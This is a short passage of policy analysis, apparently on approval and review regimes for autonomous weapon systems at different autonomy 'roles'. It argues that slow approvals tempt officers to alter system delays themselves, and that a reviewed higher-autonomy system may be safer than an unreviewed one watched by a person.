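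A ban on role 6 could make drift more likely if units badly need the speed. If Tally's headquarters could request a limited trial of role 5 and get an answer within two weeks, its officers would have less reason to change the delay themselves, but many would do so if the answer took a year. However, officials who approve every request within two weeks may not be examining any of them, and the review would then be as much a formality as the officer's click.

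With the same model in the same wood, a reviewed system in role 6 is probably safer than an unreviewed one in role 5, even though a person watches the unreviewed one. Reviewers would have seen the reviewed system's error rate on lorries, set its limits and made sure it stopped at the boundary. It could still kill a lorry driver, but the officials who approved it could then compare the strike with its test results and withdraw their approval.
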